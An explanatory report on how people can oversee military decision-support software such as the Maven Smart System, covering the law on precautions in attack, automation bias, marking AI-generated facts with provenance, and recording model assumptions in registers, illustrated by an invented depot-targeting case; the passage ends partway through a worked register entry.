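# Human oversight of military decision-support systems: marking AI use, exposing assumptions and training operators to see when they fail

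## What military decision-support systems do and who answers for their use

A military decision-support system is software that displays or analyses information, makes predictions or proposes options for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces have relied on such software for decades. Air-defence crews use it to spot objects in the sky, planners to work out how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel, and targeting staffs to estimate how much a given bomb would damage the buildings around a target. With machine learning, one system can now sort intelligence, propose targets, estimate civilian harm and draft a plan of attack, work that used to be divided among many people. People still decide whether to act, and human oversight means making sure they can tell when the software is wrong.

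These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once switched on. Public debate has mostly been about the weapons, but Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that software used earlier in the decision process may matter more. They also question the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, when in some cases the software seems to have weakened the human role.

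### Describing, predicting and recommending

In 2024 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of military decision-support systems that it had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and prefaced with its own observations. The systems' outputs can be descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A descriptive output reports what is there, for example that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle. A predictive output estimates something nobody has observed, such as where a convoy is heading, based on its size, direction and speed. A prescriptive output recommends an act, such as hitting the vehicle with long-range artillery. In practice the three often arrive together. The ICRC gives the example of a single message that classes a vehicle as an enemy tank with 85 percent confidence, labels it a threat and recommends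 the artillery.

An analyst can check the software's description of an image against the image itself. A prediction of intent is much harder to check because no sensor measures intent, so the software infers it from behaviour that accompanied hostile intent in the past. A recommendation adds a judgement about what counts as success. Holland Michel points out that the software's measure of success, such as serious wounds to standing personnel, may not match what success and lawfulness mean in practice. The ICRC urges particular caution with tools that predict or prescribe.

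### Where the assumptions come from

Every decision-support system relies on assumptions, which are things that must be true for an output to be reliable but that the system does not check, or checks only in part. For example, software can count the calls between two mobile phones, but it is an assumption that the calls reveal an organisational tie between two people and that each phone has only one user.

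People write the assumptions in rule-based software. An older missile-warning tool, for example, raises an alarm when an object meets set criteria for size, altitude, speed and trajectory. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the code can read a threshold and dispute it. But engineers can only write rules for situations they anticipate.

A machine-learned classifier learns to do the same job from examples. Developers feed it thousands or millions of objects labeled "missile", and training adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until it separates missiles from everything else. Holland Michel treats each parameter as an assumption about what an object's features mean. People chose the examples and labels, but nobody wrote these assumptions. They hold as long as the world resembles the training data, and a small difference can break them. He cites a US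 Air Force targeting model that seemed to succeed 90 percent of the time but actually succeeded closer to 25 percent of the time.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets assumptions from both its training text and the people who direct it. The training text is so large that even the developers may not know everything in it. People then steer the model with written instructions and the documents they let it search. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, has a tool that picks out and summarises State Department cables likely to affect its work. The tool is presumably built on a language model. Somebody has to define what "likely to affect" covers, and training shapes how the model applies that definition to each cable. Whoever reads the summary also assumes that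 it leaves out nothing important.

### One nomination, from sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a walled depot outside a river town, and software flags a truck in the yard as a rocket launcher. The *developer* is the company that trained the model, months earlier, on imagery from a desert campaign. The *integrator*, either a firm or a military office, connected the model to the drone feed and a database of known sites, and set the score above which a detection appears on screen. The database lists the depot as a munitions store, based on a two-year-old report. An *analyst* compares the detection with other intelligence and nominates the depot as a target.

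The *operator* works with the system and passes on, corrects or rejects its output. Here the operator calls up a proposed weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and a summary drafted by a language model, and sends them on. A *legal adviser* examines whether the depot qualifies as a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The *commander*, who has authority to approve the action, decides whether it goes ahead.

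Real headquarters divide the work in different ways, and one person may hold two of these roles. Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving as stages of targeting, usually in a cycle, and note that a decision-support system can be used at every one. An early mistake can do serious harm because later stages build on it. If the truck is an ordinary lorry, the choice of weapon, the harm estimate and the summary will all be based on the mistake. Nobody in the chain is well placed to notice it, because the developer has never heard of the river town and the commander may not know about the desert.

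A model that tests well can still be wrong about most of the trucks it flags. Suppose it flags 90% of real launchers and only 2% of other trucks. Among 10,000 trucks, of which 50 are launchers, it will flag 45 launchers and 199 other trucks, so fewer than one in five flags will be correct. How much to trust a flag therefore depends on how common launchers are around the town, which the model does not check.

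### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts and which the US company Palantir has since greatly expanded. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It can then list targets by type, rank them by importance, identify the friendly unit best placed to strike, and propose a line of attack and a munition. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

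Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. The US military has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and other companies had been brought in to replace Anthropic.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that a five-year contract in 2024 was meant to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. On 1 October a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Outside the United States, NATO and Ukraine use it and Poland is acquiring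 it, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

Maven's growth could complicate oversight. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. The ICRC wants users to be able to check an output against another source, and replacing these systems may leave fewer sources to check against. The Marine Corps also describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Fully explaining why an output appeared may therefore require both the government's records and the contractor's.

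Reviewers also have to keep up with the pace of targeting. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, or about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The strike on a school in Minab came on the first day of that campaign. The average is not the review time per target, because teams work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

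### What the law asks of people

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, still applies when software proposes the target. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one. They must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. An attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law that binds every state.

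In the invented case, verification means checking whether a two-year-old report about the depot still holds. The duty to suspend an attack means that somebody must keep checking after the commander has approved it. Much depends on what counts as "feasible". If a system can fetch last week's imagery in seconds, it is hard to argue that a second look was not feasible.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, it accepts that commanders may use computer analysis, but notes that they must in any case assess the information available from all sources. It adds that relying solely on one system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. Zhou and Greipl, respectively a legal adviser at the ICRC and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, also argue that outputs may inform human judgement but must not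 replace it, because the legal tests are qualitative and depend on context, so nobody can convert them into the clear numerical goals that software handles well. They also see uses that would help civilians, such as gathering open-source information on where they are or recommending the weapon that would harm the fewest.

Holland Michel argues that a series of strikes that harmed no civilians would not by itself prove that the people involved had met their obligations. In his example, every strike follows a system's recommendation, but nobody in the chain of command understands how the system works. His conclusion is persuasive for a practical reason as well as a legal one. The record is evidence of how the system performs under the conditions in which those strikes took place, and people who do not know what the system assumes cannot tell when those conditions have ended.

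The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* state that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Several states and NATO have added their own policies. Holland Michel expects the principle to be hard to apply, because the last person to handle a system may be blamed for a technical failure, or blame may be divided among so many people in the chain that nobody is held responsible.

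### When an assumption fails

An invalidating condition is a circumstance that makes one of a system's assumptions false, so the system's output should not be relied on. In June 2015 an airstrike on a bomb factory in Al Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The model that estimated collateral damage left out secondary explosions, so its low estimate was valid only if the target contained nothing that would explode. The explosives in the factory were the invalidating condition, and the planners knew what the factory made. A military official said during the investigation that this knowledge should have made it unreasonable to trust the estimate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged".

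Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what it fails to report, partly explains why people who know better fail to object. According to Holland Michel, a long run of correct outputs leads operators to discount the chance that the next one is wrong, even when they know the error rate. An output that fits their expectations has a similar effect. He cites the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, where the air-defence crews probably knew that their systems took no data from air traffic control but apparently still remained certain. A single bad output can have the opposite effect, leading people to ignore a correct warning about civilians. Training reduces some of these errors but has little effect on the most deeply rooted ones, and few studies have examined machine-learning systems in military settings.

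Marking AI use, recording assumptions and training operators are three responses to this problem, and each is weak without the others. Suppose the summary of the depot carries an AI mark, a statement that AI produced or altered the information. The operator learns from the mark that software drafted the text, but not what to doubt in it. The operator also needs a record of the assumption that the depot still stores munitions, together with an indicator, an observable sign that the assumption is wrong, such as families' cars at the gate every morning. The record is useful only if the operator can tell from the mark which outputs it applies to. Under time pressure, operators will not read even a good record unless they have practised stopping a nomination when the cars appear. Exercise staff need the record to stage that failure. When an exercise or a real operation exposes an unlisted assumption,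 somebody has to add it to the record, or the next operator will be unprepared for it.

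## Marking where AI was used

An AI mark is useful only if it changes what somebody checks before the commander decides. For example, a mark might read "software identified the truck as a rocket launcher from this morning's drone video; nobody has compared this with another source". The operator would then know to open the video, because the mark is attached to a single claim and shows what still needs checking. A notice that software drafted a depot summary doesn't show the operator which claims to check.

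### On the system, the product or the single fact

The easiest way to mark AI use is to put a notice on the whole system, such as a banner stating that the software uses AI, which only has to be written once. The commander learns that any output might come from a model, but not which ones do. That can be enough when the software does one job and users see the raw material anyway. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pentagon tool of roughly this kind, GAMECHANGER, which uses a language model mainly to find policy documents that its users can read. A banner would be nearly useless on the Maven Smart System, because the commander needs to know which parts of the combined picture a model interpreted.

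The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US military, marks individual products. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) that goes around every product no person has touched. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the template includes a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. This distinction is useful because software that only distributes an analyst's report may send it late or to the wrong people, but cannot misidentify an object in the image. NGA's software fills in the disclosure automatically, so people have to agree on the categories but don't have to label each product.

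A single label on a product is enough when one process made all of it. It is much less useful for a report in which an analyst wrote four paragraphs and a model wrote the fifth. NGA's label is also one agency's practice, not a rule for the whole US military. In May 2026 Whitworth's successor announced a framework that will cover AI governance at the agency (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

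Marking each fact separately is the most burdensome approach. The database needs extra fields for every entry, every connected system has to preserve them, and screens become more crowded. But the commander can see that a model identified the truck while a person measured the distance to the nearest house. The burden is justified for target folders because a strike may depend on one fact among dozens, and because people often copy single facts out of folders. A force that cannot mark every fact should at least mark those that help determine whether the object is a military objective and how many civilians are near it.

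### Why the word "AI" is too coarse

Wood and colleagues want researchers, developers and policy-makers to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the technology instead, for example a large language model or a computer-vision system. They survey the software that armed forces use or may soon use, and ask what goes wrong with each kind. A facial-recognition system such as Clearview AI's can match the wrong face, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted speech, may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A chatbot may fabricate a statement. A valid criticism of one system may therefore not apply to another, and a regulation written for all of them may prove unworkable. The word "intelligence" also encourages people to expect abilities that the software lacks.

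Official definitions of AI are broad. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, abstracting those perceptions into models and using the models to formulate options for information or action. Both the model that flagged the truck and the one that drafted the summary could fit that description.

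Wood and colleagues are writing about public and academic debate, but their argument applies more strongly to labels on intelligence. An operator with two minutes and a one-word mark cannot work out which technology is meant the way a journal reader can from the rest of the article.

A mark has to include more than the name of the technology. Wood and colleagues point out that a system for analysing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake, but that the second is more dangerous because its output is much closer to a strike. For reasons of length, they largely leave out the circumstances of use, but a mark has to include some of them. Computer vision applied to this morning's video of the river town deserves more trust than the same model applied to last winter's video. One product may also need several marks if it comes from a platform that combines technologies,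 such as Palantir's MetaConstellation, which runs computer vision, language processing and other models on different streams of data.

A label that says only "AI" still has one use. As a machine-readable tag, it lets an auditor search for every item that a model touched.

### What a useful mark contains

The mark should begin with what the software did, preferably as a verb such as "detected", "translated", "summarised", "estimated" or "ranked", because each task needs a different check. An operator who doubts a detection can look at the image, but one who doubts a translation needs a linguist.

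The mark should also identify the model and its version. The commander will rarely read this, but without it nobody can connect an output to the tests that the model passed. NGA has started to accredit models and has set criteria for model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs. It had accredited two models by May 2025, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). The version matters because models can now change during an operation. Whitworth described an NGA system called GAMBLER that allows new models to be trained in the field within hours or days, instead of the months it used to take. If a unit discovers that one version confuses lorries with launchers, it needs to find every nomination that relied on that version.

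The marking should also give the date of the input data, which people easily confuse with the date of the output. If a language model summarises a two-year-old report today, the summary will carry today's date, but the reader needs to know the report's date.

The last item is whether a person checked the result, and how. "Human-reviewed" is too broad a label, because it could describe an analyst who clicked "accept", one who watched the original video, or one who compared the truck with a radar image from the same hour. A mark should record the check and the evidence used, or that nobody has checked. It would also help to record whether the analyst saw the software's answer before looking at the evidence, since automation bias can make a second opinion less independent than it looks.

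The full details of how AI was used will not fit beside a symbol on a map. A short code beside the symbol can link to a provenance record, which stores the output's sources and their dates, the models used and the people who changed the output. The code can also link to the assumption register, a maintained list of the assumptions the system relies on.

### Five facts reduced to one line

Suppose the target folder for the depot contains these five facts, two of them from AI.

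| Fact | Origin | Date of the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The depot stores munitions | Human source's report | Two years ago | None since |
| The truck in the yard is a rocket launcher | Computer-vision model | This morning | Analyst viewed one frame |
| The depot stands at the listed coordinates | Analyst, from satellite imagery | Last month | Second analyst repeated the measurement |
| A man at the depot expects "a delivery tonight" | Speech-translation model | Yesterday | No linguist has listened |
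| The nearest homes are 180 metres away | Analyst, from satellite imagery | Eight months ago | None since |

A language model summarises the folder for the commander: "Active munitions depot with rocket launcher on site; delivery expected tonight; nearest homes 180 metres away."

The line is easy to read, but it leaves out every doubt. It puts the two-year-old report in the present tense. The word "active" appears nowhere in the folder, so the model must have inferred it from the truck and the phone call. The man on the phone could have meant anything from rockets to flour by "delivery", but next to "munitions depot" the word suggests weapons. The claims also seem to confirm one another, but if the analyst accepted the truck as a launcher because the database already listed a munitions store, the folder contains less evidence than the summary suggests.

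Labeling the whole line "AI-generated" would be accurate but would hardly help, because the commander would then doubt the distance to the homes, which a person measured, as much as the translation, which no linguist has checked. Marking only the AI facts would draw suspicion away from the oldest and perhaps weakest fact in the folder, which came from a human source. Human facts therefore need dates and checks too, though not model names.

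A less misleading summary might read, "Listed as a munitions store two years ago. Software flagged a launcher this morning and translated a call about a delivery tonight; nobody has confirmed either. Homes were 180 metres away eight months ago." It is about twice as long, which is a drawback in a busy headquarters. Where only one line will fit, the summary could give the oldest date and the weakest level of confirmation among the facts it summarises, with a link to each fact, for example "oldest source two years; two claims unconfirmed".

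### Keeping the mark attached

A mark typed into a document is lost when someone copies a sentence from it into a chat message. To prevent this, software can store the mark as metadata, which is structured information about a piece of data, and bind it to that data. The system gives each fact an identifier and records the mark in fixed fields, which it places inside the file, in a wrapper around it, or in a separate record that points to it. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the fact or the mark, and signs the hash digitally. A receiving system recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. A match shows that nobody has altered the fact or the mark since the signing, but not that the mark was correct.

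Copying marked text between systems is simple if both recognise the format of the mark. When text arrives without a mark, the receiving system should display "origin unknown", because readers may assume that a person wrote it.

A summary is a new item, so it should get its own mark for the summarising, plus links to the marks of the facts it draws on. When two merged databases have conflicting entries for a building, the system should keep both entries with their marks instead of silently choosing one. When the entries agree, the links can show whether both came from the same drone flight, in which case the analyst has only one piece of evidence. Metadata is lost in a screenshot or a radio call, so the people passing on the fact need a short spoken form, such as "software detection, unconfirmed".

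NATO already has standards for binding labels to data, designed for security classifications. STANAG 4774 sets the format of a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind metadata such as that label to a file or message. Neither defines the contents of an AI mark, but allies could bind such a mark to data in the same way if they agreed on its fields.

US intelligence analysts have long had to do by hand much of what an AI mark requires. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), which the Federation of American Scientists dates to January 2015, requires a citation wherever a specific judgement depends on a source. The citation should lead to the most original source suitable for use and give its originator, its date and an identifier for retrieving it. Analysts must add a description when the information in a source is much older than the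 source's publication date, as in a fresh summary of the old depot report. Downgraded copies should keep their sourcing, modified where needed to protect secrets.

Related rules cover some of the rest. ODNI's *ICD 203* tells analysts to identify the methodologies behind their judgements as well as the sources, which would naturally seem to include a model. ODNI's *ICD 208 Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) asks for sourcing that helps readers decide quickly whether to reuse a product. Pangea Research notes that neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 told analysts how to document their use of an AI tool. In December 2024 ODNI signed a standard, ICS 206-01, for citing public and commercial data, including services powered by AI, Federal News Network reported. But the new standard doesn't cover a model that analyses the military's own drone video, because that source is neither public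 nor commercial.

ICD 206 has two gaps that matter for targeting. It covers analytic products that an intelligence agency sends to readers outside the agency, so it may not cover a folder that a headquarters compiles for its own commander. In urgent or time-sensitive military operations, ODNI also allows an agency to issue a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later, possibly after the strike. Automatic marks such as NGA's avoid this delay, which is a better reason to use them than saving analysts' time.

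### What a label does to judgement

Two survey experiments with the same task offer some evidence on whether such labels change decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then did ten rounds with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

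After a participant's first answer, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right. This produced eight experimental conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

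People who knew least about AI switched to follow it about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for those with a modest background and about 16 percent for those with the most. This pattern suggests that a little familiarity makes people more willing to defer, though switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The claim of extensive testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human.

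Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey, which dates from 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds and the public in 11.6 percent. (Descriptive tables in the same paper give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, in a similar ratio.)

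In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3 percent of rounds (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3).

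Both groups also seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of these rounds, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The public sample had 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45 percent of those rounds would make about 1,580 rounds with advice. The paper's total is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own judgement.

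West Point's training may not explain the difference between the groups. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the other group. They also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the training was responsible.

The comparison among cadets is more useful for designing marks. The words "AI algorithm" served as a bare AI mark and made almost no difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human one. The statement about testing mattered much more, with cadets switching in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Neither description had a significant effect among the young members of the public.

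Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is reasonable, but in this experiment the claim of testing did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised that. A mark that mentions testing could lead operators to accept wrong outputs along with right ones. It should therefore mention tests only if they covered conditions like the present ones, so a mark on a model used in a river town should not cite tests done in the desert.

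### Distrust, clutter and secrecy

The word "AI" did not make people throw away good information in these experiments, though some commanders will worry that marks do this. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, when the adviser was still in testing, people switched more often for the AI than for the human. The worry is better founded once users have seen a system fail, which, as Horowitz and Kahn note, deepens distrust even of a normally reliable system. Marks should therefore be detailed, so that an operator who has learned that one translation model mishandles the local dialect can stop relying on its translations and still use the imagery.

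The objection that labels create clutter is harder to answer. Whitworth said that NGA receives millions of detections a day. If each carries a visible label, people will stop noticing the labels, as they have with cookie notices on websites. The aircraft experiments cannot show how fast this happens, because nobody did more than ten rounds after practice. The best available solution is to store a full mark with every item but display only the parts that should change a decision, such as a note that nobody has checked the fact that makes the depot a lawful target. Forces also need a threshold for what counts as altering information. A corrected spelling needs no visible mark, but a rewritten sentence does, because rewriting can easily turn "possible launcher" into "launcher".

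Marks may also help an enemy. Anyone who obtains a mark naming the model, its version and the date of the imagery learns something about what the force can detect and which model to deceive. NGA would not give Breaking Defense an image of its template or the full text of its disclosures. ICD 206 already handles a similar problem with human sources. When an agency downgrades a product for wider release, it may reduce a citation to an unclassified identifier, which readers with the right access can use to look up the rest. An AI mark could work the same way, with an ally receiving "software detection, not independently checked" and a code. An ally who has to decide on a strike and cannot look up the code needs the age of the data and the kind of check more than the name of the model, so the agency should remove the name first.

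## Finding and recording the assumptions in a system

Nobody has written down most of the assumptions in a decision-support system, so a unit has to find them before an assumption register can help an operator. The easiest way is to take one output and one decision at a time, for example the "rocket launcher" flag on the truck at the depot and the decision to nominate the depot as a target. A register for the whole of Maven would be too vague to warn an operator about a particular truck. A small team asks what must be true for the flag to be right, sorts these assumptions by source, keeps those that could change the decision and writes an entry for each. It then tests the entries, because some will be wrong. The team should include the developer, the integrator, an operator and somebody who knows the area, since each probably takes for granted something that another would question.

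### Five origins

A decision-support system rests on assumptions about its input data, the learned model, the objective, the adversary and the user. Sorting them this way shows who can check them. An intelligence analyst can find out how old a report is, but only the developer knows what imagery the model was trained on.

Input data has to be current and complete. The two-year-old report on the depot may no longer be accurate, and an out-of-date target record appears to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Missing data is harder to notice than old data. Before US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the attack aircraft's guidance system. According to Holland Michel's study for the ICRC, this contributed to the mistaken belief that the hospital was a Taliban compound.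 A screen that shows no protected sites looks the same whether there are none nearby or nobody has loaded the list. A team can base its first questions about any input on the factors that ODNI suggests analysts use to describe a source, which include its accuracy, completeness, age and possible deception.

A learned model is reliable only where conditions resemble its training data. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. The developer who trained the depot's truck model on desert imagery took the same risk, probably without noticing.

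The objective is whatever the software counts as success or harm. Holland Michel describes a planning tool set to put speed above everything else, which is the wrong priority if civilians are present. Such choices are easy to miss because the software is working as designed. In the depot case, an estimate of civilian harm that counts only people in nearby homes would leave out a driver delivering flour to the yard.

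Most detection software also works best when the enemy isn't trying to fool it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. He considers it effective in large offensives against unhidden targets. An enemy can also add false targets with decoys or fake radio signals. The ICRC holds that armed forces must always expect such deception, so "no deception" belongs in the register as an assumption the enemy will try to break.

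The user needs enough time and skill to check the output. Probasco and colleagues argue that a language model used to summarise reports for a trained intelligence officer could not responsibly be given to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors. Because the software is the same in both cases, testing it alone would not expose the problem. An operator who trusts a system too much may not realise it, and the rest of the team may not notice either.

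### Why broad tasks hide more assumptions

Software has to assume that things it can measure, such as speed, indicate hostility, and Holland Michel argues that more complex tasks require more such assumptions. In his example, a simple tool reports only that a vehicle is moving faster than the others around it, and the user decides whether it is a threat. A more complex tool might rate the vehicle as hostile because it is driving unusually, has come from a particular area and has appeared soon after an enemy attack. This rating depends on assumptions about normal driving, the area and the timing, and on how the software combines them, but the user sees only the rating. Each task that the software takes over adds assumptions and removes a chance for a person to question one.

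The US data analytics system SKYNET made a mistake of this kind. Using location and phone data, it gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda than many of the group's members. A reporter who covers an armed group may visit the same places and speak to the same people as its members do, for different reasons.

Holland Michel's argument needs some qualification. A simple tool leaves the assumption that a speeding car is dangerous with the user, who may never write it down either. And if every parameter counts as an assumption, as he suggests, an image classifier with a single task has far more assumptions than a hand-written program that plans a whole campaign. It is more useful to count the judgements that a person used to make and the software now makes. In the depot summary, one of these was calling the site "active".

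Before listing assumptions, a team should settle what the system is for. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask how well defined and understood a system's scope is, and which uses are appropriate. They want extra scrutiny for software that predicts what people will do. A program can predict where a ballistic missile will land because missiles obey well-understood physical laws and there is plenty of directly relevant data. Uprisings follow no such laws, and there are at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. The brief also notes that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated.

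Probasco and colleagues expect that when a tool's scope is vague, operators will unknowingly use it for tasks nobody has validated. Early demonstrations, for example, presented some chatbots as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone.

A team can find assumptions by writing the tool's scope as a single sentence and questioning every word. "Detects wheeled rocket launchers in daytime drone video over open ground" suggests assumptions about wheels, daylight, cameras and terrain. If a tool does too much for one sentence, the team should write one for each permitted use. Some questions will remain unsettled however much data the team collects. Probasco and colleagues compare them to tossing a fair coin, where many tosses will show that the odds are even but not how the next one will land. If the register includes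 an assumption about the enemy's next move, the entry should state that nobody can verify it in advance.

### Methods from intelligence and planning

US forces already have ways of finding assumptions in intelligence reports and plans. These methods need some adapting for software, because a unit usually cannot change a trained model the way planners can change an assumption in a plan.

In a key assumptions check, intelligence analysts write their conclusion in one sentence and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, when it might be false, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what would change if it were wrong. For the conclusion "the truck in the yard is a rocket launcher", the list should include the assumption that the tubes on the truck are launch tubes. Somebody who knows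 the river town might mention that farmers there carry irrigation pipe on flatbed trucks every spring, which the developer could hardly have thought of. Similar confusions have killed people. In December 2008, according to Holland Michel, decision-makers approved an airstrike on civilians in Gaza after mistaking the oxygen tanks they were carrying for rockets.

The check is one way to meet ICD 203, ODNI's directive on analytic standards, which requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to use techniques that reveal and mitigate bias. ODNI's *Objectivity* page also lists a duty to distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements. ODNI wrote these standards for people. When a model makes the judgement, an analyst has to separate it from the underlying intelligence afterwards, which is easy to forget because the word "launcher" on a screen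 looks like information.

The key assumptions check tends to produce a long list, which the tests in JP 5-0, the US joint planning doctrine, can shorten. As quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, the doctrine describes an assumption as something "presumed to be true in the absence of facts", and requires it to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. If an operator can establish a fact with a phone call, calling is better than recording an assumption in the register. Requiring assumptions to be essential removes many of the rest. For example, identifying the truck doesn't depend on the drone's clock being right to the second, although predicting where a convoy will be would.

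Planners who find an assumption unrealistic can drop it and rewrite the plan. But when a unit's model relies on an unrealistic assumption, such as that the enemy has no decoys, the unit has to keep the assumption on record and restrict how it uses the model. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, which can fire autonomously, is a precedent for such restrictions. Probasco and colleagues note that crews enable the autonomous setting only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol.

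The assumptions that survive still need to be ranked. One way to do this is assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for US Army clients. James Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that leaders had not expected to fail or had forgotten they were making. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it. For each assumption that is both, Dewar has planners look for signposts, which are warning signs that it is failing. They also choose shaping actions to protect it and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

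In the depot's target folder, the coordinates are load-bearing but not very vulnerable, because a second analyst repeated the measurement. The belief that the tubes are not irrigation pipe is both load-bearing and vulnerable. Pipe stacked beside the fields in spring would be a signpost that this belief may be wrong. As a shaping action, the developer could retrain the model on local trucks. As a hedge, the unit could require a second view of any truck before nominating a site.

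Dewar presents the method as a way to test and improve existing plans, which suits software that a unit has already received. Its weakness is that it depends on what the team considers plausible, so local knowledge matters more here than a better form. A team that has never visited the river town will not think of pipe trucks, let alone judge whether they are plausible.

### A worked entry

The entry below is for a different invented system, a classifier that flags military vehicles in drone video of a main road. The team wrote the entry when the front line was close and many civilians had left.

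| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | About one vehicle in five on this road is military. |
| Evidence | On 3 May analysts identified 500 vehicles by eye, of which 100 were military. The classifier flagged 90 of those 100 and 20 of the other 400. |
| Owner | Head of the imagery section |
| Expiry | 17 May, or earlier if the front line moves |
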